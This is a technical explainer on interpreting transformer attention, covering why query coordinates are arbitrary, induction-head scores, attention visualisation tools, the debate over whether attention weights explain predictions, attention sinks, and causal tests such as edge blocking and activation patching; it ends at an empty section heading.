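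Sharing keys also affects comparisons between heads. Two heads with separate keys can each have a different Λ, so the third coordinate of a query in one head need not correspond to the third coordinate in the other. Heads in the same group use the same coordinates, and we can score a query from either head against their shared keys. But the cosine between the two queries still depends on the choice of Λ.

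Some models also normalise their queries and keys before taking the dot product. *SwiftQK* (2026) cites the image model ViT-22B and several recent series of open language models as examples. In the version that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, the head divides each query by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. It does the same to the keys, with separate gains. The query's original length then no longer affects the scores, except through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that multiplying a token's vector by any positive number leaves its normalised query, and so its scores, unchanged.

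Normalisation restricts Λ because a general Λ would change the lengths of different queries by different factors, and normalising them would then change the scores. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scalings avoid this, and none of them changes a cosine. Cosines between normalised queries therefore have a fixed meaning if the researcher records the queries before the model applies the gains. After that step, the cosines can change even when the scores don't. For example, multiplying the first query gain by 10 and dividing the first key gain by 10 stretches the first coordinate of every recorded query but leaves every score the same. If the model applies RoPE after the gains, the two gains in a plane have to change by the same factor to keep the scores the same.

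### The actual weights of a trained model

One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights. Nobody multiplied the first row of W_Q by 10, so the cosine between two queries in the trained model is a fact about that model, as Yao, Li and Liu accept. For some purposes, such facts are useful. For example, the condition numbers that Lee measured for keys would also change under Λ, but they are the right figures for estimating how rounding affects calculations with those particular keys.

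Training also favours some equivalent weights over others. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out that rotating the weights leaves this penalty unchanged, but multiplying them by a general invertible matrix does not. With diag(10, 1, 1, 1), the first row of W_Q would contribute 100 times as much to the penalty. Extreme rewrites are therefore unlikely to arise in training. Kim found only mild imbalance in eight public models, where scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise the sizes of paired weight matrices. But matrices of equal overall size can still have large imbalances between individual directions, and these are the imbalances that change cosines.

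Training experiments suggest that a query's coordinates depend on details that don't affect the final function. Morrow trained small language models on Shakespeare and tracked W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T, which measures the imbalance between a head's query and key weights. In theory, training with infinitely small gradient steps preserves the imbalance in the random starting weights. Plain gradient descent did keep it nearly constant, but AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, changed it considerably, most in the earliest layer. Rebalancing the weights every 200 steps during AdamW training left the overall loss about the same. The models were small and the published curves show a single representative run, but this is enough to show that two optimisers can leave queries in differently stretched coordinates.

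For this reason, Yao, Li and Liu ask researchers to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs when they make a wider claim, such as that transformers in general represent some relation as an angle between queries. KeyDiff meets part of this requirement, since Park and colleagues tested the rule on Llama and Qwen models. Their tests are reasonable evidence that training tends to produce distinctive keys that attract attention, but weaker evidence about the geometry of any particular head, because the models differ in much more than their random seeds.

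### Measurements that don't depend on the coordinates

The objection does not apply to dot products between a query and the model's own keys, because Λ changes both vectors and the changes cancel. Λ therefore doesn't affect score differences, attention weights, or tests of whether a change to the query would alter the pattern on a given text. A researcher can also score a saved query against keys that the same head produces on new texts.

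It is also possible to carry the query back into the residual stream. Without rotary encoding, the unscaled score is

q_i · k_j = (W_K^T q_i) · x_j

The vector W_K^T q_i has the same dimension as the residual stream, and it gives the direction in the residual stream at position j that raises the score. Changing the query and key coordinates with Λ leaves this vector unchanged, because W_K^T Λ^(−1) Λ q_i = W_K^T q_i. With RoPE, there is one such vector for each distance between i and j. We can use these vectors to compare two heads with unrelated query coordinates, since both read from the same residual stream.

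Copying a query from one run of a model into another is safe because both runs use the same weights, so the query and keys are in matching coordinates, as a dot product requires. If the model were rewritten so that each query q became Λq and each key k became Λ^(−T) k, copying Λq would give the same attention pattern. A separately trained model has its own arbitrary coordinates, even if it has the same architecture and performs equally well. Copying the query into that model would produce scores from a query and keys in different coordinates.

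## What can be learned from attention patterns alone?

An attention weight means the same thing in every equivalent version of a model, unlike a query's coordinates. But each pattern covers only one text. To find out what a head does in general, a researcher has to look at patterns from many texts, and the conclusion depends on which texts they choose and how they summarise the patterns.

### Ways of displaying a pattern

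The simplest display shades each token of the text by its weight in one row of the pattern. For the last position of "The Colosseum is in the city of", the final token of "Colosseum" might be dark and the others pale. To see every row at once, researchers plot the full pattern as a heat map, with a row for each query position and a column for each position it might attend to. The causal mask leaves the upper right half empty. A head that attends to the previous token produces a line just below the diagonal, and a head that always attends to the first token fills the first column.

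For example, suppose the text is "A B C D A B C D", where each letter is one token. The table gives invented weights for the last four rows of one head's pattern.

| Query position | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | A (5) | B (6) | C (7) | D (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | | | |
| B (6) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| C (7) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
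| D (8) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The large weights form a diagonal stripe. From the second A, the head attends to the first B, the token that followed A last time. Heads that do this, called induction heads, help a model continue a sequence it has already seen once.

Heat maps become hard to read on long texts, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 weights per head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for exploring attention heads, which colours each query token by the largest weight in its row. In the example, the second A would get 0.80, B 0.70, C 0.90 and D 0.80. The user can hover over a token to see the rest of its row. The tool also groups texts from a dataset by their largest weight, so a researcher can start with the texts on which the head attends most sharply. A large maximum means little near the start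 of a text, where there are few tokens to attend to. At the second position, it is always at least 0.5.

### The induction score

With thousands of heads in a model, nobody can look at every pattern, so researchers compute scores that measure how closely each head fits a known type. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score on a sequence of N tokens repeated once:

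I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ A_(i, i−N+1), where i runs from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The entry A_(i, i−N+1) is the weight that position i puts on the token after the previous occurrence of its own token. In the example, N is 4, so i runs from 5 to 7 and the score is

(0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80

The sum leaves out the last row because the token that followed the first D belongs to the second copy. A head that spread its attention uniformly over all visible positions would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 in the same three cells and score 0.17. Bajaj and colleagues use sequences of 1,000 tokens, for which uniform attention would score about 0.0007.

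The score can also be computed on ordinary text. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) builds a table the same size as the attention pattern, with a 1 wherever the token at the query position matches the token just before the attended position and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the pattern by this table cell by cell leaves only the attention that fits the induction rule. HeadVis similarly averages the attention weights on position pairs that fit this rule over a standard dataset.

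The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of formula. Bajaj and colleagues studied eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and report mean induction scores between 0.26 and 0.54, with little variation between heads. A typical head in these models would put a quarter to a half of its attention on the one token that induction predicts. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a much more localized mechanism in smaller models, where three to six heads form the induction circuit. Xu uses a single repeated pair of tokens among random filler, and measures attention relative to a baseline. The results are hard to compare because the models, inputs and measures all differ. Induction scores are more useful for ranking the heads of one model on the same texts.

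Any such score finds only the pattern it defines. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts and attend to a concept's last token. If "Colosseum" has four tokens, an ordinary induction head about to copy the word attends to the first token, while a concept-copying head attends to the fourth. The concept-copying head could have a low induction score even if it reliably helped to repeat the word, so the paper adds a separate score for attention to the last token.

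An average also doesn't show how attention varies between positions. A score of 0.80 could come from a head that gives the predicted token a weight of 0.80 every time, or from one that gives it a weight near 0 in a fifth of cases and near 1 in the rest. The second head might respond only to certain kinds of token, and the individual rows would show this.

### BertViz and AttentionViz

Earlier tools displayed queries and keys alongside attention patterns. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, which draws attention as lines between tokens. One view shows all of a model's heads as a grid of small pictures. For BERT-Large, a language model Google released in 2018, the grid has 384 patterns for every input, one per head. Another view shows each coordinate of a query and of the keys, with their products.

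Vig used this view on a head in GPT-2 whose attention faded gradually with distance. The queries were nearly the same at every position except the first, so Vig concluded that the attention was largely independent of the text's content. The similar queries support this but don't prove it, because they could still match keys that depend on content. Comparing the head's patterns on many different texts would test the conclusion more directly. Vig also traced the fading to a few coordinates, though equivalent weights could spread it over many.

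*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots each head's queries and keys from 200 sentences as points in a single picture, so that many texts can be seen at once. Queries should lie close to keys with which they have a large dot product, but with the raw vectors they often didn't. Yeh and colleagues therefore shifted all keys by the same vector, and multiplied the queries by c and the keys by 1/c. Neither change affects any attention pattern. Afterwards, the average correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2.

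Some heads produced striking shapes, such as a spiral in BERT that came from a head that attends to the next token. Yeh and colleagues confirmed this by looking at the attention in individual sentences. One researcher they interviewed still doubted whether such pictures could be trusted, because the methods that reduce 64 dimensions to two or three distort distances.

AttentionViz can also hide the first token, which receives most of the attention in many GPT-2 heads, and rescale the remaining weights. This makes weaker connections visible but exaggerates them. If a row of attention weights is 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, hiding the first token turns the other three into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their ratios stay the same, but the head still gives the second token only 6% of its attention.

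### A head that matches rhymes

HeadVis is a tool that shows attention patterns, scores and query plots together. Anthropic's *headvis* code is public. In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offered the tool for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads. Luger and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

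The investigation started with induction heads, which were found by sorting heads by induction score. Early layers mostly contained heads that copy literally, while heads in the middle layers often matched tokens that were related but not identical. One of these had an unusual pattern on a poem. Some of its attention was ordinary induction, from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". But its largest attention weight was from "gleam", a word that had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

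The pattern shows where the head attended, and the words suggest it was matching rhymes, but it could also have been matching the shared letters "eam" or just the ends of lines. To find out, Luger and colleagues used QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. A feature is a component of the model's activations that a person can describe. In the strongest pair, the query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching sounds. As in literal induction, the head copied what it attended to, so attending to a line break made the model more likely to predict a line break.

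A researcher without access to features could test the same idea using attention patterns. Replacing "dream" with "theme" would keep the rhyme but change the spelling. If the head still attended from "gleam" to the line break, it would probably not be matching letters.

The induction score misses rhymes because it counts only identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists. A low score is weak evidence that such heads don't perform some form of induction.

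### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic identified a head in an early layer of Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention patterns on a broad dataset and found two more behaviours.

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | A line break | A previous line break |
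| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The last two appear because the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and splits many long words into pieces.

These may be three separate behaviours, but the pattern doesn't prove it. For example, years and long words could be one behaviour, since in both cases the head attends from a later piece of a split string to an earlier one. The head might compute similar queries for these tokens even though they look different to a reader.

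Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest, where the output is what the head copies from the attended token, multiplied by the attention weight. They analysed the query, key and output vectors for these pairs separately, and in each set the behaviours formed distinct clusters along the first few components. The labels on the points came from fixed rules about tokens, such as a three-digit token directly after a "1", so the groups were defined independently of the analysis.

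The query plot therefore added evidence that the head distinguishes years from long words before it compares them with any keys. Luger and colleagues still treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses. They give two reasons:

- The directions in which the vectors vary most may not affect attention. In the worked example, the queries (4, 2, 6, 0) and (4, 2, −6, 0) would be far apart in a plot but give identical patterns.
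- Behaviours may differ only in directions with little variation, which the first few components leave out. They would then look like a single cluster.

The query and key plots also depend on the head's partly arbitrary coordinates, but the output plot doesn't, because the head writes its outputs into the residual stream. Finding the same three groups in the outputs therefore adds to the query plot's evidence for separate behaviours. When Luger and colleagues applied the method to a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, they found one continuous cloud, which didn't show whether that head has one behaviour or many.

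They are fairly confident that the line-width head does several unrelated things, because almost every example they looked at fitted one of the three descriptions. A more direct test, which they have not yet done, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether their combined output matches that of the original head.

### The missing years

Luger and colleagues found the years behaviour but still didn't have a full description of it. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the examples suggested that the head treats them alike. QK attribution was consistent with this, as it matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed.

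They then put different years into a fixed prompt, one at a time, and recorded the attention from the last three digits to the "1". The head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the patterns on dataset examples nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

A researcher who browses texts with large attention weights sees cases where the head attends, and might never see a text about 1995 among them. The attributions had a similar limitation. Each one explained the score for a single pair of tokens, so a list of them for years that worked can't reveal the failures.

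The sweep used only attention weights. It found the limit because it covered all the relevant inputs, including those for which the head did not attend. A query vector from one example would not have replaced the sweep, since every year after 1986 has its own last three digits and may produce a different query. But the sweep used only one prompt, so the cut-off could differ in other contexts. It also doesn't show why the head stops at 1986.

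Anyone who wants to run a similar sweep on an open model will probably need to write some code, because users can't type new text into the open-source release of HeadVis.

### Hand-picked examples, averages and narrow prompts

Many heads do more than one thing, so it is easy to misname a head based on a few good examples. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that sometimes promotes the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". On other texts, the same head promotes an acronym of earlier words or copies an earlier token. A researcher who tested it only on days of the week would call it a successor head and miss its other behaviours.

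It seems to be common for an attention head to have several unrelated functions, at least in small models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers into features and classified 81.9% of heads as having several unrelated functions, based on the features most associated with each head. The figure depends on judgement, because a head that responds to several kinds of context could be seen as doing either many things or one general thing.

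Labelling each head by its highest score causes a related error. Xu measures six kinds of attention for every head, including attention to the first token, to the previous token and to the token that induction predicts. In a model with 410 million parameters and several with about a billion active parameters, at least 70% of heads scored highest for attention to the first token. Some of these heads also attended substantially to the token predicted by induction, but a single label per head would hide this. Xu instead ranks all heads by their score for the behaviour of interest, even if another score is higher, and then tests the leading candidates by removing them.

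Averaging patterns over heads loses even more information. Suppose a layer has ten heads, and at the end of the Colosseum prompt, seven of them put 0.90 of their attention on the first token. An eighth puts 0.80 on "Colosseum", and the other nine heads put none there. In the averaged row, the first token gets at least 0.63 and "Colosseum" gets only 0.08, which nearly hides the layer's most specific information, that one head attends mainly to "Colosseum".

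The attention row averaged across heads also doesn't determine the layer's output, even if the researcher knows every value vector. Each head copies different information from the positions it attends to. If one head attends to "Colosseum" and another to "city", swapping their patterns leaves the average the same but can change the output. The average shows how much attention a position receives overall, but not which information moved.

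Narrow prompts help isolate one behaviour, but they can't show what else a head does. A dataset of only fixed-width text would have revealed just one of the line-width head's three behaviours. Similarly, repeated random tokens can reveal literal induction, but they contain no rhymes or translations.

A broad dataset avoids this but makes rare behaviours hard to find. None of the top examples for the multiple-choice head contained a multiple-choice question, because such questions are rare in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues already knew about the head's multiple-choice behaviour from earlier work with narrow prompts. For another head, which attends between places and people, they found a rule by writing their own sentences, but then had trouble recognising it in the dataset examples.

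## Does a high attention weight mean the model used that position?

A high attention weight doesn't by itself mean the model used that position. Attention weights show how a head averaged the values, but researchers who ask what context a model used usually want to know which parts of the text the prediction depended on. A position can receive most of a head's attention without affecting the prediction, or receive little and affect it a lot.

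### Three gaps between weight and use

The head's output is h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O v_j, so position j contributes its transformed value, W_O v_j, multiplied by its weight, A_ij. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their transformed values have lengths 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the second position contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the weight.

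Even a large contribution may carry information that came from another position. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", an early head could copy information about the landmark from "Colosseum" to "is". If a later head at the last position then put a weight of 0.9 on "is", the model would appear to rely on the verb, although the information came from "Colosseum".

Later layers may also leave a head's output unused, or cancel it by adding the opposite vector to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a clear case of cancellation in Llama 2 7B. The second layer's MLP adds extreme values, known as massive activations, to a few coordinates of the residual stream at certain tokens. These values remain through most of the network, until the second-to-last layer's MLP removes them by adding nearly opposite values. This example involves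 MLPs, but attention heads write to the same residual stream, so a later layer could cancel a head's output in the same way.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about these problems before transformers dominated language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for models with one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM. A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word already reflects the words around it.

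They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared how each measure ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ was 0.08–0.47 for gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and 0.05–0.44 for the effect of deleting each word. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the averages for gradients rose to 0.48–0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the BiLSTM mixing information between words.

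Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would give different predictions. They shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" and gave almost the same prediction. The search usually succeeded, but not for patients whom a model had classified as diabetic from their hospital notes. In those cases, a few words probably determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

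Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019, *Attention is not not Explanation*) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text. Jain and Wallace instead used an optimiser to find new weights for each text separately, and didn't show that any trained model would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights, one weight per word, lead to the same single number.

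They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news classification tasks, a model that weighted every word equally scored within 0.01 of the normal model on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. If attention fails to explain predictions on such tasks, that is little evidence that it would fail on tasks that require it. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. On one of the medical tasks, the attention weights for one of the two classes varied widely between these models, so the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found were less remarkable there.

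Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to make similar predictions with different attention and tested whether the resulting weights were as useful as the originals. They gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes words separately. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
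|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better on three tasks and about equal on the fourth, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But the words that help another classifier may not be the ones this model's prediction depended on, so both papers can be right. Neither result conflicts with the claim that a query acts only through its row. Jain and Wallace showed that the steps after the row can produce the same prediction from different rows.

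### Separators, short vectors and mixed tokens

The debate soon extended to transformers, including BERT, whose inputs contain [SEP], a token that separates passages. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads often give [SEP] very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the predictions.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained this by measuring the length of each weighted transformed value. On 992 Wikipedia extracts, [SEP] generally contributed little because its transformed values were short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed value was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These lengths also varied widely within heads, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one. Common words had shorter transformed values than rare ones, but their attention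 weights were not systematically lower. BERT therefore discounted common words mainly through the length of their transformed values, which a plot of the weights would not show.

*On Identifiability in Transformers*, which proved that many patterns can give the same output, proposed a different correction called effective attention. It removes the part of each row that cancels out when the head averages the values. Suppose positions 1 and 2 in our worked example have the same value and position 3 has an unrelated one. The weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.455, 0.455 and 0.090, because the output depends on the first two weights only through their sum. In BERT's middle layers, this correction removes the peak of attention on [SEP].

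The two corrections can disagree. A position with a very short transformed value keeps its full effective attention unless its value is redundant with the others, and in BERT, texts of fewer than 64 tokens have no such redundancy. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would be small for this position, but it ignores direction, so it counts two contributions of length 0.5 even if they point in opposite directions and cancel out. The length of a contribution is easier to interpret, though, and it doesn't depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

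Neither correction shows where the information in a value came from. To measure this, *On Identifiability in Transformers* uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. After BERT's first layer, the token at a position contributed a median of 30.6% of its own vector. This share fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after all twelve. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

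A learned linear map still identified the original token correctly for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. So it is reasonable to use the label "Colosseum" to say where a head attended, but the label doesn't describe everything the head could copy from that position. The position's vector can mix in information from tokens on both sides in BERT, but only from earlier tokens in a causal language model.

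*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends finding which input tokens mattered with methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and deletion, rather than with attention weights. Serrano and Smith's experiments, summarised in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, support this. Removing attention weights in an order based on gradients changed classifiers' outputs sooner than removing the largest weights first.

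### Moving attention in language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether changing attention changes behaviour in four small language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. With the largest constant, 2, the average weight on these tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

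The models did not consistently improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, although that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so its net change was about zero.

This is good evidence that more attention on a class of tokens doesn't automatically make a model use them better. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the experiment changed every head at once, including any heads to which these tokens were irrelevant. Dangal and Shakya also checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of their null results are at distances of 40 to 90.

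The shift was also smaller than the method would suggest. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to unboosted tokens by e², about 7.4. If the boosted tokens already hold a share p of the attention in a row, their weights rise by a factor of 7.39 / (1 + 6.39p). We calculate that a rise of 16 to 24% in a single row requires p to be about 0.8, so either these tokens already had most of the attention or later changes in the network offset much of the boost. The null results don't show what a large shift would do.

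Dangal and Shakya also compared how fast attention falls with distance and how well models retrieve a name from earlier in the text. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. Attention falls faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so this result fits the view that the fall in attention predicts retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against that view. A better argument for their position is that both models retrieved more reliably at longer distances even though attention fell, but the spacing between the facts also changed with distance.

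### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights can predict use quite well if a researcher first learns which heads to rely on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that estimates how much a model's response depends on each source, which may be a token or a sentence of the context. For each head, AT2 adds up the attention on the source's tokens and averages this over the tokens of the response. The score for source s is then

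score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention from head h and θ_h is a coefficient learned for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding every source with probability 1/2. They chose coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original response changed.

For example, suppose head 1 puts 0.70 of its attention on source A and 0.10 on source B, and head 2 puts 0.10 on A and 0.80 on B. Averaging the heads gives A 0.40 and B 0.45. If hiding sources has shown that head 1 matters much more, the coefficients might be 1 and 0.1, which would give A a score of 0.71 and B 0.18.

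In one real example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the question asks about a kicker's shortest field goal. The head with the highest coefficient attended to the distances 27, 21 and 25 yards in the passage, while the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Across several summarisation and question-answering datasets, AT2 predicted the effect of hiding sources better than average attention or gradients did, and it performed about as well as a method that needs many extra runs for each new response. Average attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models tested. AT2's coefficients also worked well when learned from a general dataset instead of the task at hand.

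These results don't show that attention weights alone measure use. The coefficients come from experiments that removed sources, and they incorporate how much each head's output tends to matter later in the network. But AT2 has only one coefficient per head, so it can't correct for cases where a head attends strongly to a position with an unusually short value vector. AT2 takes little compute, which makes it useful for choosing which sources to test. A researcher who needs to be sure about one response can then hide the top few sources and measure the effect.

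When a model writes a long answer, some of the context's influence passes through the text it has already generated. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extend attribution methods to include these indirect routes. Suppose an answer depends 0.2 on prompt sentence A, 0.1 on sentence B and 0.7 on an intermediate sentence that the model generated. If that sentence depends 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, then

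A: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

B: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

Direct influence alone would rank A above B. Including indirect influence improved the faithfulness of attributions by up to 40% on average in tests. The calculation assumes that influences multiply along a path. It also sets negative influences to zero, so it can miss a sentence that made an answer less likely.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

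An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of attention from many other positions but contributes little content. In many heads of a language model, almost every row of the attention pattern has its largest weight on the sink, so anyone reading these patterns has to decide what that weight means.

One reason for sinks is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to one, even when the head has found nothing relevant. A head that should leave the residual stream alone can do so by attending to a position whose transformed value is near zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that models must form a sink to solve a task in which they should act on a trigger token and otherwise do nothing. It also describes a head in Llama 2 7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely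 to the first token on Wikipedia text. Replacing softmax with a function that lets all the weights be zero eliminates sinks. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), treats the success of such changes as strong support for this explanation, but notes that the explanation doesn't yet account for how sinks develop during training.

The mechanism that directs attention to the first token differs between models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's residual stream vector both jump at around layer 2. Sun and colleagues locate the source of the massive activations there too. Given this timing, the long vector probably contributes to the sink in this model. Normalisation turns a vector dominated by a few extreme coordinates into nearly the same vector every time, which gives heads a stable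 key to match. But when Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation in their own experiments, they could suppress massive activations and keep the sinks, so transformers don't need these activations to form a sink.

GPT-2 works differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces its sink to three parts of the model: a constant vector added to every query, the first MLP's effect on the position information, and the key weights. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. The constant vector can produce a sink because it affects every row in the same way. If a head adds a constant b to each query, then

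(q_i + b) · k_j = q_i · k_j + b · k_j

and the last term doesn't depend on the query position i. If b · k_1 is large, the first token gets a higher score from every position, whatever the text there contains. Other models form sinks without some of these parts, so the GPT-2 explanation doesn't apply to all transformers.

Sinks don't always have values near zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast a vector to many positions. The attention patterns look the same, but a broadcasting sink's value has a normal length, and every position receives nearly the same update. They found both kinds in the image model DINOv2-G. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the normal length, while a group in deeper layers had values of normal length.

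They then changed the sinks in pretrained image models to test this interpretation:

- For sinks with short values, setting the value to zero had little effect on the model's final representations. Giving the sink an ordinary value, or preventing other positions from attending to it, disrupted them.
- For broadcasting sinks, removing the contribution did change the representations.

In image models, every position can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information about the whole image and pass it to other positions. In a causal language model, the first token can't attend to any later token, so its vector is the same in every text that begins with that token. Heads could still use it to add a constant vector, but it can't carry information about the rest of the prompt. Large weights on a first token are therefore especially poor evidence about what context the model used.

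### Experiments that test use

To find out whether a prediction depended on a position, a researcher has to change something and see whether the prediction changes. The main options, which test different things, are to block an attention edge, remove or replace the source text, or change the value that a head copies.

Blocking an edge means setting the score s_ij to minus infinity, so that position i can't attend to position j. Softmax then redistributes the blocked weight over the other positions, which can have a large effect of its own. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose transformed value is zero, and 0.1 on a position whose transformed value has length 5. Blocking the sink raises the other position's weight to 1, so the length of the head's output grows from 0.5 to 5.

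| Change | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.5 |
| Set the sink's weight to zero after softmax | 0.5 |
| Block the edge to the sink before softmax | 5 |

Blocking the edge makes the output vector ten times as long, even though the sink contributed nothing. A researcher using only this test might conclude that the head had read something important from the first token. This is a practical concern because Fesser and colleagues' sinks with short value vectors behaved this way. Removing the weight after softmax isolates the position's own contribution, but the row then sums to 0.1, whereas it always sums to 1 in the unmodified head.

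An attention edge is also only the direct route between two positions. If the researcher blocks attention from the last position to "Colosseum" in every head and layer, information about the landmark can still reach the last position through "is" or "city". Hiding "Colosseum" from all other positions blocks these routes too. If the model still answers "Rome" after the first change but not after the second, the information probably travelled through another token.

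Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide sources in this second way, by masking the sources' tokens in every layer and head. Deleting the text from the prompt also removes the information, but it changes the distances between the remaining tokens, which affects attention scores in models with rotary encoding. Replacing the text with something of the same length keeps those distances the same and leaves a natural sentence. The researcher can also choose a replacement that should lead to a different answer, such as another landmark.

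These tests can miss information that the text contains twice. If two sentences both state that the Colosseum is in Rome, hiding either one may change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide random combinations of sources, so some of their runs hide both sentences, but AT2 adds the sources' scores together and can't fully represent this kind of redundancy. The model's own answer can also be a second source. In the field goal example, the response first gives the shortest distance as 21 yards and then lists all three distances. When the model writes "21" again in the list, it could copy the number from its previous sentence, so hiding the passage at that point would understate how much the answer depended on it.

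Activation patching on a value tests what one head copies. If replacing the value at "Colosseum" with one from the Louvre prompt moves the output towards "Paris", the head was passing on information about the landmark, and later layers used it. A value from another prompt is usually a better replacement than zero because the model was never trained with values missing at ordinary tokens.

### What the query adds

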